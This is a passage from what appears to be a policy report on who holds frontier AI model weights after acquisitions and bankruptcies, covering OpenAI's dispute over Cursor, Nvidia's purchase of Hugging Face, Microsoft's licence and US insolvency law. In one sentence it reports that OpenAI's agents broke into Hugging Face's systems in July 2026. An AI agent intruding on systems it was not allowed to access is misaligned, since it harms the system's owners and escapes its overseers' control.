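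Both episodes involved companies that had since become part of SpaceX. Although xAI remained a separate legal entity, OpenAI counted the conduct of both X and xAI against SpaceX.

OpenAI had a limited time to cancel its contract with Cursor under a change-of-control clause. It proposed to end Cursor's access on 12 November, giving the longest notice the contract allowed, and to provide no new models in the meantime. Cursor would therefore not get Astra, which OpenAI was about to release and would soon rate as Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI referred to "a new level of accountability" for making sure that customers used Astra within its terms.

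Cursor had little protection against this. Its co-founder Michael Truell, by then a SpaceX executive, replied that the company had trusted OpenAI's platform "to be neutral infrastructure for our business", according to tbreak. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) explains that the EU's rules on switching cloud services protect customers who leave a provider, but not those the provider drops.

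On 12 November, OpenAI extended access instead of cutting it off, and Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that it set no new deadline. SpaceX renamed the tool from Cursor to Grok Build on 30 November. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the tool and adds the GPT-6 family, including Astra. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) adds that OpenAI said technical progress by the two teams made the arrangement possible.

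It is hard to tell from this whether OpenAI's check on its customer worked. It arguably did, because the clause put a large and distrusted buyer under pressure to negotiate, and SpaceX accepted tighter terms than Cursor had before. But OpenAI had commercial reasons for both decisions. Its own coding product, Codex, competes with Cursor, and OpenAI had been in court with Musk for much of the year. According to Clubic, the news site TechCrunch guessed that OpenAI reversed its decision because it wanted revenue from a popular tool before its planned stock market listing, and that SpaceX hoped to rent computing power to OpenAI. Nobody has confirmed these guesses. Because the protections are secret, outsiders cannot judge whether they address the conduct OpenAI complained about in August or whether OpenAI just decided to accept the risk.

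### Withdrawing access and recalling weights

OpenAI had this choice because Cursor used its models through an API and never possessed them. Each request carried a key tied to a customer account, so OpenAI could end Cursor's access simply by rejecting its key. Constantin explains that under the August plan, individual developers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor's editor with their own keys, at standard prices.

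Suppose instead that OpenAI had delivered the weights so that Cursor could run the model on its own machines. SpaceX would have acquired a working copy along with the company. OpenAI could have cancelled the contract, demanded deletion and sued if SpaceX refused, but the model would have kept running until SpaceX chose to stop it or a court forced it to. OpenAI could have withheld new models just as effectively in either situation, because it would not yet have handed them over.

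A customer with hosted access keeps the answers it receives and can train another model on them, as xAI did. Cutting off the customer stops new answers but does not affect a model already trained on the old ones, which is presumably why the December agreement covers outputs as well as the models themselves. Training on answers, known as distillation, takes computing power and skill and usually produces a weaker copy than the weights would. Hosted access is therefore still much safer than handing over the weights when supplying a dangerous model to a customer whose owner may change.

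### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs the main website where AI developers share models, so it has copies of a great many weights files that belong to other people. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy the company for $12,930,300,000. Nvidia said that over 18 million people use Hugging Face's collection of 500,000 datasets and more than 3 million models. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face has described itself as close to profitable, so Nvidia is not rescuing a failing company.

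When a company that hosts developers' model weights is acquired, the developers keep their title and licences, but the buyer gains control of the disks. The effect depends on whether the weights are public.

The sale has little effect on the custody of public weights files. Anyone could download them before the sale, and neither Hugging Face nor its new owner can recall those copies. The new owner can still remove a model from the site, which makes further copies harder to find. It also runs the access controls that some developers use to make people accept conditions before downloading. It can see which accounts download which models, information that would interest a company that sells chips to most of the industry and develops its own models.

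Private files raise a more serious custody question, because Hugging Face also stores models that only authorised users can open. These may include unreleased weights or versions fine-tuned on confidential data. Once the sale closes, Nvidia would own the storage, and it may compete with some of the customers who use it. A purchase of shares leaves Hugging Face's contracts in place, and reading a customer's files would normally breach them, but Nvidia would appoint the people who enforce that rule. A customer can encrypt its files with a key that only it holds, although Hugging Face could then store the model but not run it.

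Nvidia's published promises are about openness. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that Hugging Face "will remain an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem" and will support models from every developer. He also wrote that users would be free to choose their own cloud services and chips, and would not need Nvidia's hardware. Hugging Face's co-founder Clem Delangue told CNBC that he and his colleagues would stay and run an "independently neutral platform" within Nvidia, according to DW. In the announcement, Huang did not mention private model files or name anyone outside Nvidia who could hold the company to its promises.

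The sale may still improve security. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and a site that stores many companies' models will also attract deliberate attackers. Nvidia has far more money and engineers than Hugging Face, and Huang promised to use them to make the platform safer and more reliable. A developer with private weights on the site has to weigh a lower risk of theft against the discomfort of storing them with a competitor.

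Nvidia has not yet closed its purchase of Hugging Face and expects to do so in the first half of 2027, according to *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the US Justice Department had asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI. One of them said the department had also examined Nvidia's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. That purchase had also worried specialists who depended on SchedMD, and Nvidia had responded by promising continued open access.

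The department's question is about competition, but it is closer to custody than the CMA's questions about Microsoft and Inflection, because control over distribution partly determines who can get a model. It does not cover what Nvidia could do with files that nobody distributes. The wait gives customers time to move their private models elsewhere, but they would have to rely on Hugging Face to erase its backups.

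### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

Microsoft probably has more extensive rights in OpenAI's models than any other outside company has in a frontier developer's work, though it has never bought OpenAI. It owns 27% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*, and has a licence that the two companies last amended on 27 April 2026. The licence covers OpenAI's intellectual property for models and products through 2032 and is now non-exclusive, according to Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership*, which give these terms in the same words.

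The previous agreement, of October 2025, gives more detail on what the licence covers. It separated research from models and products. Microsoft's rights to research, which the companies defined as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems, were to last until 2030 or until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), whichever came first. Research included models that OpenAI intended only for internal use or research. It did not include weights, model architecture or the code for running and fine-tuning models, all of which Microsoft kept its rights to.

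This is therefore a rare case in which the parties have publicly named weights as part of a licence. Microsoft's licence from Inflection covered property that existed on a certain date, but its licence from OpenAI appears to cover each new model that OpenAI turns into a product until 2032. The April sentence on the licence refers to models and products but not to research. It is unclear whether the special rule for research still applies, and therefore whether Microsoft has any claim to a model that OpenAI considers too dangerous to release.

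Microsoft's data centres must contain working copies of at least some OpenAI models, although a right to weights does not in itself prove that a company has a copy. Microsoft remains OpenAI's main cloud partner, and OpenAI's products appear first on Microsoft's Azure cloud unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. Since April, OpenAI has also been free to serve its products through any other cloud. Each additional cloud company that runs a model on its own machines needs the weights there in usable form. The amendment therefore also allows more companies to have frontier weights on their premises, though the press covered it mostly as a loosening of commercial terms. How much access those companies' staff have depends on encryption and unpublished contracts.

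The public summaries do not cover a sale or failure of OpenAI, so the consequences depend partly on general law. If another company bought OpenAI's shares, OpenAI would remain the licensor and Microsoft would normally keep its licence, unless the contract lets one side terminate on a change of control. If a buyer took only the models, it would usually take them subject to the licences OpenAI had already granted. Microsoft could then go on using weights the buyer owned, which could lower the price and would make any promise of sole custody worthless. In a bankruptcy, US insolvency law has its own rules on whether OpenAI could drop the licence as a burden.

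If OpenAI collapsed, Microsoft's practical position would be stronger than its legal one, because the copies in its data centres would still run whatever a court decided about the licence. Microsoft also has the engineers and computing power to use them, which a lender or an investment fund would lack. This is somewhat reassuring, because an experienced company could keep the models' safeguards running. But a plan to secure OpenAI's weights would have to include Microsoft, and by now perhaps other cloud companies.

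"Through 2032" could mean that Microsoft must stop using OpenAI's models at the end of that year, or that it receives nothing new after that date but keeps what it has. On the first reading, someone has to make sure that Microsoft deletes its copies, and the summaries do not say who.

### Copies and deletion

Announcements are fairly reliable about who bought what, for how much and when control passed. Stock market filings can be more reliable, because a company that misleads its investors may have to compensate them. But investors read filings to judge what shares are worth, and the number of copies of a model hardly affects that unless one leaks.

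A count of the copies of Grok 4.5, for example, would have to include server copies, backups, training checkpoints and anything that Cursor's engineers had received during the joint work. At its release, customers could use the model in Grok Build, in Cursor and through SpaceXAI's developer console. These may have shared one group of servers, or each may have had its own. SpaceXAI may have a complete list, but the launch announcement doesn't give enough information to compile one.

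Full acquisitions also weaken the usual incentive to check deletion. A buyer of assets has good reason to insist that the seller delete its copies, but a buyer of the whole company gets those copies too and has no reason to demand this. Stray copies may remain with a former contractor, an old cloud host or a losing bidder that tested the model. Only the new owner can enforce the agreements covering these copies, and it may not know that the copies exist. Under a long licence, the licensor has to make sure that the licensee deletes its copies. If OpenAI failed before 2032, the buyer of its assets would have to press Microsoft to delete its copies, perhaps without any of the staff who knew what OpenAI had sent.

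Musk disclosed xAI's use of OpenAI's outputs when he testified under oath. None of the companies had announced it.

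## What US insolvency law does with model weights

A company that files for bankruptcy in the United States must list its property and debts under penalty of perjury, so a failing AI developer may have to disclose more about its models than a healthy one would announce. The rules that decide who gets the weights are decades old, and *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026), a survey by the law firm Morgan Lewis, found virtually no cases that offer guidance on applying them to AI. Builder.ai's parent company filed in June 2025, but that case was mostly about alleged fraud, including claims that the company had exaggerated its AI. Predictions about what a court would do with frontier weights therefore have to be based on the statutes and on cases about other property, such as waste oil and gravel.

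### What goes into the estate

Companies use two main kinds of bankruptcy. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself, usually under its existing managers, who have most of a trustee's powers. In Chapter 7, a trustee takes over and liquidates the company. The difference matters for custody of the weights because a Chapter 7 trustee is typically a lawyer or accountant and may take charge of the servers after the engineers have left.

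A bankruptcy filing creates an estate, made up of everything the company owns or has rights in, for the benefit of its creditors. Section 541 of the Bankruptcy Code defines the estate so broadly that it almost certainly includes model weights, whatever kind of property they turn out to be. But as Chafetz and colleagues stress, the estate gets no more rights than the company had, a principle the Supreme Court confirmed in *Mission Product v. Tempnology* (2019). The weights of a developer that trained its own model therefore enter the estate with fewer restrictions than those of a developer that fine-tuned somebody else's.

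A company's security before it files for bankruptcy affects what the estate can protect. According to *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, an alert from the law firm Baker Donelson, weights are usually protected as trade secrets, if they are protected at all. That protection requires reasonable efforts to keep them secret, and distressed companies have often cut their security budgets and staff. Such cuts make theft easier and weaken the estate's claim against anyone who leaves with a copy.

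### The halt on creditors and the exception for regulators

The filing also bars everyone from taking possession of estate property, exercising control over it or enforcing a lien against it, under section 362 of the Bankruptcy Code (GovInfo, *Title 11—Bankruptcy*). The bar lasts until the property leaves the estate or the court lifts it. Meanwhile, a lender cannot seize weights that secure its loan, and an unpaid cloud host would take a serious legal risk by deleting them.

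The automatic stay offers less protection for copies that are already outside the company. In *City of Chicago v. Fulton* (2021), a case about impounded cars, the Supreme Court held that merely keeping estate property does not count as an act to exercise control over it. A former contractor could probably argue the same about keeping an old backup, at least until a court ordered the contractor to hand it over.

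The automatic stay does not stop a government body from bringing or continuing proceedings to enforce its police and regulatory powers, or from enforcing a non-monetary judgment. The exception also covers organisations that act under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so Congress has already exempted the control of one dangerous technology from the stay. Courts are supposed to read the exception narrowly. It exists to protect public health and safety and does not cover a government's financial interest in the debtor's property, according to a legislative note reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal research service. Courts distinguish between the two using a pecuniary interest test and a public policy test, according to the Justice Department's *Bankruptcy and Government Regulator Part II*.

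An agency that ordered a bankrupt developer to keep a model with dangerous cyber abilities offline should pass both tests. But the exception only removes an obstacle, so the agency would need to get the power to give that order from another law. An agency that lacks the power to order a solvent company to secure its weights does not gain it when the company goes bankrupt.

### How a court-approved sale works

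Most bankruptcy sales of a whole business take place under section 363(b), which allows the trustee to sell property outside the ordinary course of business after notice and a hearing. Courts generally approve a sale if the company has a sound business reason for it and has run a fair process. Anyone with a stake in the case can object.

Transactions in the ordinary course of business need neither notice nor a hearing. A developer that normally delivers its model to corporate customers could therefore argue that it may keep doing so during the bankruptcy case, including delivering the weights, without telling the judge each time. A court might well disagree if the model was unusually capable or the customer unusually obscure, but it could consider the question only if someone noticed the delivery.

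Section 363 also shortens the antitrust review of large purchases. Most deals have a 30-day waiting period, but in bankruptcy it ends on the 15th day after the agencies receive the filing, unless they or the court extend it, according to the section's text on GovInfo. Congress wanted to spare estates that lose money every week. The section provides for an outside review of a sale's effects on the public only when a company wants to sell personal data against its own privacy policy. A consumer privacy ombudsman then advises the court, as happened with the genetic testing company 23andMe, but nobody has a similar role in sales of dangerous models.

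The buyer can usually take the assets free of other people's interests in them. Section 363(f) lists five conditions, any one of which is enough:

- other law permits such a sale
- the holder of the interest consents
- the interest is a lien, and the price exceeds the total value of all liens on the property
- the interest is in genuine dispute
- a court could compel its holder to accept money instead

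The last condition can apply broadly. In a 2025 ruling summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute, a professional body, the court found the condition met because a foreclosure could have forced the holders to accept money.

A sale order gives the buyer limited protection. *The New Distressed Asset*, a guide to AI bankruptcies by the law firm Spencer Fane, distinguishes liability for what the bankrupt company did from liability for what the buyer does next. If the model was trained on pirated books, the order may shield the buyer from claims over the training but probably not from claims over its own use of the model. The same reasoning should apply to harm, so the order would not protect a buyer that removed a model's safeguards and let customers use it to attack hospitals.

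Objectors have little time to stop a sale. Under section 363(m), a successful appeal does not undo a sale to a buyer who acted in good faith, unless a court put the sale on hold during the appeal. Bankruptcy rules normally delay the effect of a sale order by 14 days, but the judge can waive the delay. In 2023 the Supreme Court slightly weakened the buyer's protection in *MOAC Mall Holdings v. Transform Holdco*. A buyer can now lose it by failing to raise it properly or in time, according to the law firm Bernstein-Burkley (2023). This does little to help those objecting to a sale of weights, since the buyer could copy the file long before an appeal court ruled.

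"Good faith" here refers to conduct in the sale. Courts look for fraud, collusion or a grossly unfair advantage, and do not normally ask how the buyer will guard or use what it has bought. Sometimes they hear almost nothing about the buyer. In December 2025 an Eighth Circuit appeal panel reviewed a sale to Blue Sun Capital for which the bankruptcy court had made no specific finding of good faith. The only references to the buyer in the record were in the trustee's account of the negotiations and the sale documents. The case did not involve AI, but the same statute would apply to a sale of weights.

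### Can a judge prefer a safer buyer?

Under bankruptcy auction rules, the assets usually go to the "highest or otherwise best" bid. The phrase comes from court practice and lets the seller consider more than the stated price. When the sweepstakes company Publishers Clearing House auctioned its assets in June 2025, it chose among three bidders. According to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York, the winning bid included $7.1 million in cash, about $378,000 to settle arrears on contracts the buyer wanted, and obligations the buyer would take over. Courts also accept that a lower bid can be better if it is more likely to close.

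All of these factors measure value to the estate. If a judge chose a lower bid only because it was safer for the public, the creditors would receive less money and would probably appeal. The judge could reasonably reply that a court should not approve a sale that puts a dangerous asset in careless hands. But section 363 contains no standard for measuring that danger, and the people who usually argue over a sale have little reason to raise it. Creditors want money, the losing bidder wants the assets, and the company's managers want to complete the sale.

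Judges can still refuse a sale that would break another law, and they can make approval depend on disclosure, as the judge in the Character.AI case did with the bidder's backer. They can also hold a buyer to promises it makes to win the sale. A judge who wanted a technical assessment of the buyer's security would probably need an agency or an expert to provide it, since a bankruptcy court has no staff for such work.

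A rule outside bankruptcy law could change the result of an auction without the judge having to weigh safety. Suppose an unvetted bidder offers $6.0 billion for a developer's models and a vetted one offers $5.2 billion. If the sale fails, the estate can get only $3.0 billion for the assets another way. A public body must clear the buyer, and the parties estimate the chance of clearance at 60% for the unvetted bidder and 98% for the vetted one. The expected value of each bid is its price multiplied by the chance of clearance, plus $3.0 billion multiplied by the chance of refusal.

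| | Unvetted bidder | Vetted bidder |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $6.0bn | $5.2bn |
| Chance of clearance | 60% | 98% |
| Value if the law requires no clearance | $6.0bn | $5.2bn |
| Expected value if it does | 0.60 × 6.0 + 0.40 × 3.0 = $4.8bn | 0.98 × 5.2 + 0.02 × 3.0 = $5.156bn |

If no clearance is required, the unvetted bid is worth $800 million more than the vetted one. A clearance requirement makes the vetted bid worth $356 million more, so even a creditor who cares only about money should support that bid. The requirement has this effect only if it is strict enough to keep the unvetted bidder's chance of clearance below about 72%.

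The result also depends on whether the estate has a backup bidder. Bankruptcy auctions often require the runner-up to remain available in that role. If the vetted bidder agreed to wait at $5.2 billion, the estate could try the unvetted bidder first and turn to the vetted one if clearance were refused. That plan has an expected value of 0.60 × 6.0 + 0.40 × 5.156, or about $5.66 billion, roughly $500 million more than choosing the vetted bidder at once. The estate would then prefer the vetted bidder only if waiting for the clearance decision cost more than that. A clearance rule would still protect the public by blocking an unsuitable buyer, but it might not give the estate enough reason to choose a suitable one first.

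### Contracts the estate can pass on

Section 365 covers executory contracts, under which both sides still have obligations to perform. The trustee can either reject such a contract or assume it, and can assign an assumed contract to a buyer. Rejection counts as a breach, and the other side normally gets a claim for damages that ranks with those of ordinary creditors.

US insolvency law weakens private promises about custody. Suppose a developer promised an investor that it would never sell its most capable model without the investor's approval. If the contract was executory, the estate could reject it, and the investor might receive a few cents for each dollar of loss. The investor could ask the court to stop the sale, but would have to persuade it that money was not an adequate remedy.

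The trustee can often assign a contract that forbids assignment, because section 365(f) overrides such clauses. It also overrides clauses that let the other party terminate because of an assignment. OpenAI could threaten to cut off Cursor after SpaceX bought Cursor because neither company was bankrupt. If Cursor had gone bankrupt and assigned its OpenAI contract to SpaceX, the assignment alone might not have let OpenAI end the contract. OpenAI would have had to rely on the exception in section 365(c)(1), which blocks assignment without consent where other law excuses a party from dealing with anyone but the original customer.

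Non-exclusive patent and copyright licences generally fall under this exception. It gives a company that licenses out its model a veto over new holders, and in some parts of the country a bankrupt licensee cannot even keep the licence for itself. Courts disagree about this. Morgan Lewis describes three approaches:

- The hypothetical test bars a company from keeping a licence that it could not assign, even if it has no plan to assign it. Federal courts in the Third, Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits follow it. The Third includes Delaware, where many large companies file.
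- The actual test, used in the First and Fifth Circuits, bars this only if the company really means to assign the licence.
- Under the *Footstar* test of the New York bankruptcy court, managers who remain in charge in Chapter 11 can keep the licence but not assign it, while a trustee can do neither.

A licensor's veto over assignment may be weaker for weights than the practitioner literature suggests. The rule against assignment is clearest for patents and copyrights, but Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably does not cover weights. If only trade-secret law protects them, the licensor would have to show that this law also forbids a transfer without consent, which is less settled. If the licensor cannot block the transfer, its remaining protection is that the trustee must provide adequate assurance that the new holder will perform the contract. A licence with detailed security duties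 would give the licensor grounds to question the buyer's ability to meet them. Section 365 has no closer equivalent to vetting the buyer, and this one depends on the terms already in the contract.

When a company that only has access to a hosted model goes bankrupt, a related question is whether its supplier can stop serving it. Law360's *If Your AI Vendor Goes Bankrupt* (2026) raises the possibility that AI vendors count as utilities or critical vendors. A utility generally cannot cut off a bankrupt customer just because of bills left unpaid before the bankruptcy. If that rule covered AI, a developer might have to keep supplying a customer it no longer trusted, although it would still hold the weights.

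### Clauses triggered by bankruptcy

Many contracts include a clause that ends them automatically if one side goes bankrupt. The Bankruptcy Code makes most of these *ipso facto* clauses unenforceable, under section 365(e) for executory contracts and section 363(l) for the bankrupt company's interest in property. According to the legislative notes in CustomsMobile's *Historical and Revision Notes*, the clauses frequently hampered attempts to rescue a business. Section 365(e)(2) makes an exception for contracts that the trustee could not assign without consent, so a model licensor that can veto assignment may also be able to terminate the licence.

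As a safety measure, a developer might agree with a government or a research partner to delete its most dangerous model, or lose its rights to it, if it ever filed for bankruptcy. Such a clause would be hard to enforce, because section 363(l) was written to prevent a bankruptcy filing from triggering the loss of a valuable asset. The ban covers only clauses that depend on insolvency, a bankruptcy filing or the appointment of a trustee. It would not cover a clause triggered by something else, such as a failed security audit or the departure of the security team, though the automatic stay might still delay enforcement.

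### Licensees who keep the technology

Section 365(n) protects companies that license technology from an owner that later goes bankrupt. Congress added it in 1988 in response to *Lubrizol v. Richmond Metal Finishers* (1985), in which a federal appeals court let a bankrupt company reject a licence for a metal-coating process, and the licensee lost its right to use the process. The Congressional Research Service (1988) described one of the bills that followed as a way to change the outcome in such cases. The Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in its report that the Senate version was meant to make clear that rejection cannot unilaterally cut off a licensee's right to use the property.

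If the trustee rejects a licence, section 365(n) lets the licensee either treat it as terminated and claim damages or keep its rights, as set out in Cooley's *Section 365(n) of the United States Bankruptcy Code* (2008). A licensee that keeps its rights must go on paying royalties. It has those rights as they stood just before the bankruptcy filing, for the rest of the contract and any extension it is entitled to. It can enforce exclusivity but cannot compel the estate to do anything else it promised, such as fix faults or supply updates. A licensee of weights could therefore end up running a model whose developer had stopped repairing its safeguards.

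The election covers "embodiments" of the intellectual property as well as the right to use it. A weights file seems to be an embodiment. If the licence entitled the licensee to a copy it had not yet received, the trustee would have to hand one over on the licensee's written demand, provided the estate had it. Bankruptcy could therefore increase the number of copies by giving one to a licensee that nobody had vetted.

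Whether section 365(n) applies to weights depends on the Bankruptcy Code's definition of intellectual property, which includes trade secrets but omits trademarks. The law firm Baker Donelson thinks a licence to weights protected as trade secrets likely qualifies, while a contract for access to a hosted service may not. A licensee outside the definition can still rely on *Mission Product*, a trademark case in which the Supreme Court held that rejection is a breach and does not cancel rights already granted.

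If OpenAI went bankrupt and rejected Microsoft's licence, Microsoft could probably elect to keep the licence through 2032, including its rights to weights. The election covers rights as they stood when OpenAI filed for bankruptcy, so it should include the models that existed then. For the same reason, a buyer of OpenAI's business could argue strongly that it didn't owe Microsoft anything newer.

### How one model comes to have several lawful holders

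A buyer can acquire a bankrupt company's intellectual property without gaining the right to royalties from its existing licences. CellNet, a maker of wireless networks for reading utility meters, sold its intellectual property to the oil services group Schlumberger, which excluded certain licence agreements from the purchase. CellNet then rejected those agreements, and the licensee elected to keep its rights to use the technology. In *Cellnet Data Systems, Inc* (Judge Nygaard, 2003), the appeals court awarded the royalties to CellNet's bankruptcy estate because Schlumberger had chosen to exclude the agreements.

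Under the same arrangement for model weights, it would be unclear who should supervise the licensee. The new owner would have a strong interest in keeping the weights secret, but it would have declined the licence, which contained the security duties. The estate would still be party to the licence, but it would be winding down and have no engineers. A buyer could avoid this problem by taking over the licence along with the weights, but it would then have to perform the developer's obligations.

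Baker Donelson advises that a section 363 sale cannot strip a licensee of these rights. That is the prevailing view, but a licensee would be unwise to ignore the sale notice. In *Precision Industries v. Qualitech Steel* (2003), another federal appeals court held that a sale free of interests ended a tenant's similar right to stay in a building after the tenant had failed to object.

Suppose a developer goes bankrupt after licensing its weights to a bank, which runs the model on its own machines, and to a cloud company under a long contract. The auction winner gets title and a copy, and the bank and the cloud company keep their copies under section 365(n). If the estate also sells a new licence at the auction, as Character.AI did with Disney, there may be a fourth holder. All of them would hold the weights lawfully, and a check on the winning bidder alone would miss the other three.

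### Lenders who bid with their debt

Section 363(k) allows a secured creditor to bid for the assets and offset its claim against the price, which lawyers call a credit bid. According to a legislative statement printed with the section, the lender may bid the full amount of its claim, even if the collateral is worth less. A lender owed $4 billion could therefore bid $4 billion for weights worth $2.5 billion without paying any cash, and a rival would have to offer more than $4 billion to beat it.

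The court can limit credit bids "for cause". In the bankruptcy of the electric car maker Fisker, an investment group had paid $25 million for the US government's loan of about $168 million, and in 2014 the court capped its credit bid at $25 million. The judge was concerned about fair bidding and the uncertain extent of the lien. Nobody has tested whether a bidder's poor information security could be cause. The case also shows how an investor can quietly acquire an asset by buying a struggling developer's debt from a bank, often at a discount, and using that debt to make a large bid at the auction.

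The lender must have a valid lien on the weights. Baker Donelson warns that weights may not fit the standard collateral descriptions in loan documents. Chafetz and colleagues point to Articles 9 and 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on commercial transactions that the states adopt individually. Article 9 covers security interests in most personal property, and weights would probably fall into its residual category of general intangibles. Article 12 is newer and covers digital assets, such as cryptocurrency, that one person can control exclusively. Weights fit it poorly because anyone with a copy can use them.

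### Foreclosure and assignments outside bankruptcy court

If a borrower defaults and has not filed for bankruptcy, Article 9 lets the lender take possession of the collateral without a court order, as long as it does not breach the peace. But a lender that broke into a server to take model weights would be committing a crime, so it would need the borrower's cooperation, the borrower's passwords or a court order. Alternatively, the lender could arrange in advance for a third party to hold a copy of the weights and release it on default.

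The lender can then sell the weights at a public auction or in a private deal. It must notify the borrower and certain other creditors, and ten days' notice is normally enough in a commercial case. Every aspect of the sale must be commercially reasonable, which protects the borrower and other creditors from a sale at too low a price. The lender may buy at its own public auction, or it may keep the collateral to satisfy the debt if the borrower agrees and no other creditor objects. No judge approves the buyer, and the public may never learn of the sale. To stop the process, the borrower can file for bankruptcy, which triggers the automatic stay.

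Start-ups also use assignments for the benefit of creditors, in which the company transfers all its assets to an assignee it chooses, often a specialist firm, which sells them and pays the creditors. The rules vary by state. In California the process usually runs without court supervision, while in Delaware the Court of Chancery oversees it. An assignment is quick and cheap, but the assignee has fewer powers than a bankruptcy trustee. No automatic stay protects the assets, lenders keep their liens unless they agree to release them, and the assignee cannot override clauses that forbid the transfer of contracts.

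That last limit helps a company that licensed out its model, because it can still use its contract to veto a new holder, but it does not cover weights that the failed company developed itself. The assignee becomes the owner of those weights and may already have a buyer. Of all these routes, foreclosure and assignment seem the most likely to transfer weights to an unvetted owner without anyone outside the deal noticing, although antitrust filings and controls on foreign buyers still apply.

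### Hazardous property and the duty to obey other laws

Bankruptcy courts have dealt with dangerous assets before. Under section 554, a trustee can abandon property that is burdensome or of little value to the estate. Quanta Resources, a waste oil processor, left contaminated oil at sites in New York and New Jersey. Its trustee wanted to abandon the property because removing the oil would cost more than the property was worth. According to the 1984 appeal decision, *City of New York v. Quanta Resources Corp* (OpenJurist), New York argued that this would endanger the public and asked the court to refuse permission until all hazardous waste had been removed and lawfully disposed of.

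In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a state law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards. The court added that this limit does not cover speculative future violations or laws not aimed at imminent and identifiable harm.

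A court could extend *Midlantic* to weights, but the case for that is weak at present. Someone would have to identify a law that made it illegal to leave the weights unguarded, and show that the danger was more than speculative. A developer's own finding that its model could attack hardened systems would help show the danger, but a general duty to publish a safety policy would probably not count as such a law. If a state did require secure storage or deletion, a trustee could comply far more cheaply than the trustee in *Midlantic*, because deleting a file costs almost nothing and most of the expense would be in finding every copy.

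*Midlantic* restricts a trustee's power to abandon property, not the power to sell it. Waste oil costs money to dispose of, so the risk is that a trustee will abandon it. Capable weights are likely to be worth money, so a trustee would prefer to sell them. The decision could keep a model from being left on a server nobody is paying for, but it would not by itself stop the trustee from selling the model to the highest bidder.

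Section 959(b) of title 28 of the US Code requires a trustee, or managers acting as trustee, to manage and operate property according to the valid laws of the state where it is situated, as its owner would have to (Justia, *Trustees and receivers suable; management; State laws*, 2019). In *Chaffee Aggregates*, a trustee asked the US Bankruptcy Court for the Western District of New York to declare his right to run a gravel pit, and the court treated section 959(b) as the controlling standard in his dispute with the town. A trustee who wilfully ignores this duty can be fined or imprisoned for up to a year under the criminal statute reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Receiver mismanaging property*.

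A state that carries out a bankrupt company's legal duty can also recover its costs from the estate. An American Bankruptcy Institute article discusses a case in which Texas plugged a bankrupt company's disused oil wells, as state law required the company to do, and sought reimbursement. A federal appeals court treated the claim as an administrative expense, which the estate pays before ordinary creditors. A state that paid to secure a failed developer's servers could make a similar claim if its law required the developer to secure them.

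Section 959(b) should apply to weights more easily than *Midlantic* does, because it does not require an imminent hazard. However, it may be hard to decide where a file is situated, since it can be on servers in several states at once. Some courts also hold that the section binds a trustee who runs a business but not one who merely liquidates it, and a Chapter 7 trustee selling weights would make that argument. Like the regulatory exception to the stay, section 959(b) enforces duties that other laws create, and none of these provisions itself creates a duty to keep weights in safe custody.

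### Are weights worth anything on their own?

Lawyers who wrote about AI bankruptcies in 2026 disagree about how much weights would sell for. Chafetz and colleagues expect some AI businesses to have little to sell. Morgan Lewis suggests that generative AI assets may have limited value if no intellectual property right protects them. Baker Donelson says a model's value may collapse if the buyer cannot get the training data, if key engineers leave or if the licence to an underlying model ends with the sale. Newer models also quickly make it obsolete.

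Spencer Fane estimates that a heavily fine-tuned language model can represent tens of millions of dollars of investment and may be the most valuable single asset in an estate. But it also says such a model may be "poisoned". Many data licences restrict assignment or let the licensor terminate on bankruptcy, and no court has decided whether a model remains usable after the licence to its training data ends.

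The firms disagree partly because they have different kinds of company in mind. Most of this literature concerns businesses that adapted or rented someone else's model. A developer that trained a frontier model itself would have no upstream model licence to lose, though it might well face claims over its training data. Any rival with its own engineers could also use the developer's weights without the original staff. The pessimists are probably right about the typical failed start-up, but their arguments apply less well to the few companies whose weights would be dangerous.

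Legal defects could also push weights towards the buyers who care least about the law. A careful company will bid less, or not at all, for a model that could bring copyright suits. A buyer that plans to use the model secretly, or in a country where the rights holders cannot easily sue, has less reason to lower its bid. This is an inference from the incentives, as no auction of frontier weights has tested it.

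Spencer Fane also notes that a failed AI company's internal messages, code repositories and engineering records can be valuable as training data, and specialist funds have begun to look for them. The same files may contain the training techniques that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found scattered across documents and conversations. An estate that restricted the sale of its weights could still reveal much of how to rebuild them by selling its chat archives to another buyer.

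### The contrast with UK administration

Administration is the nearest British equivalent to Chapter 11. A licensed insolvency practitioner, called the administrator, takes control from the directors, so an outsider has custody of the company's assets from the first day. The company, its directors or certain secured lenders can usually appoint the administrator without a court hearing. A moratorium then holds off creditors, much as the automatic stay does.

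Under English law, administrators can sell the business without asking a court to approve the buyer. They must act in the interests of the creditors as a whole and can be sued for selling too cheaply, so they too have reason to focus on price. Since 2020, the law has barred most suppliers from ending a contract merely because their customer has become insolvent. But English law has no equivalent of section 365(n), so a company that licensed weights from a failed British developer would have a weaker claim to keep using them. A British sale might therefore leave fewer companies lawfully holding the weights than an American one would.

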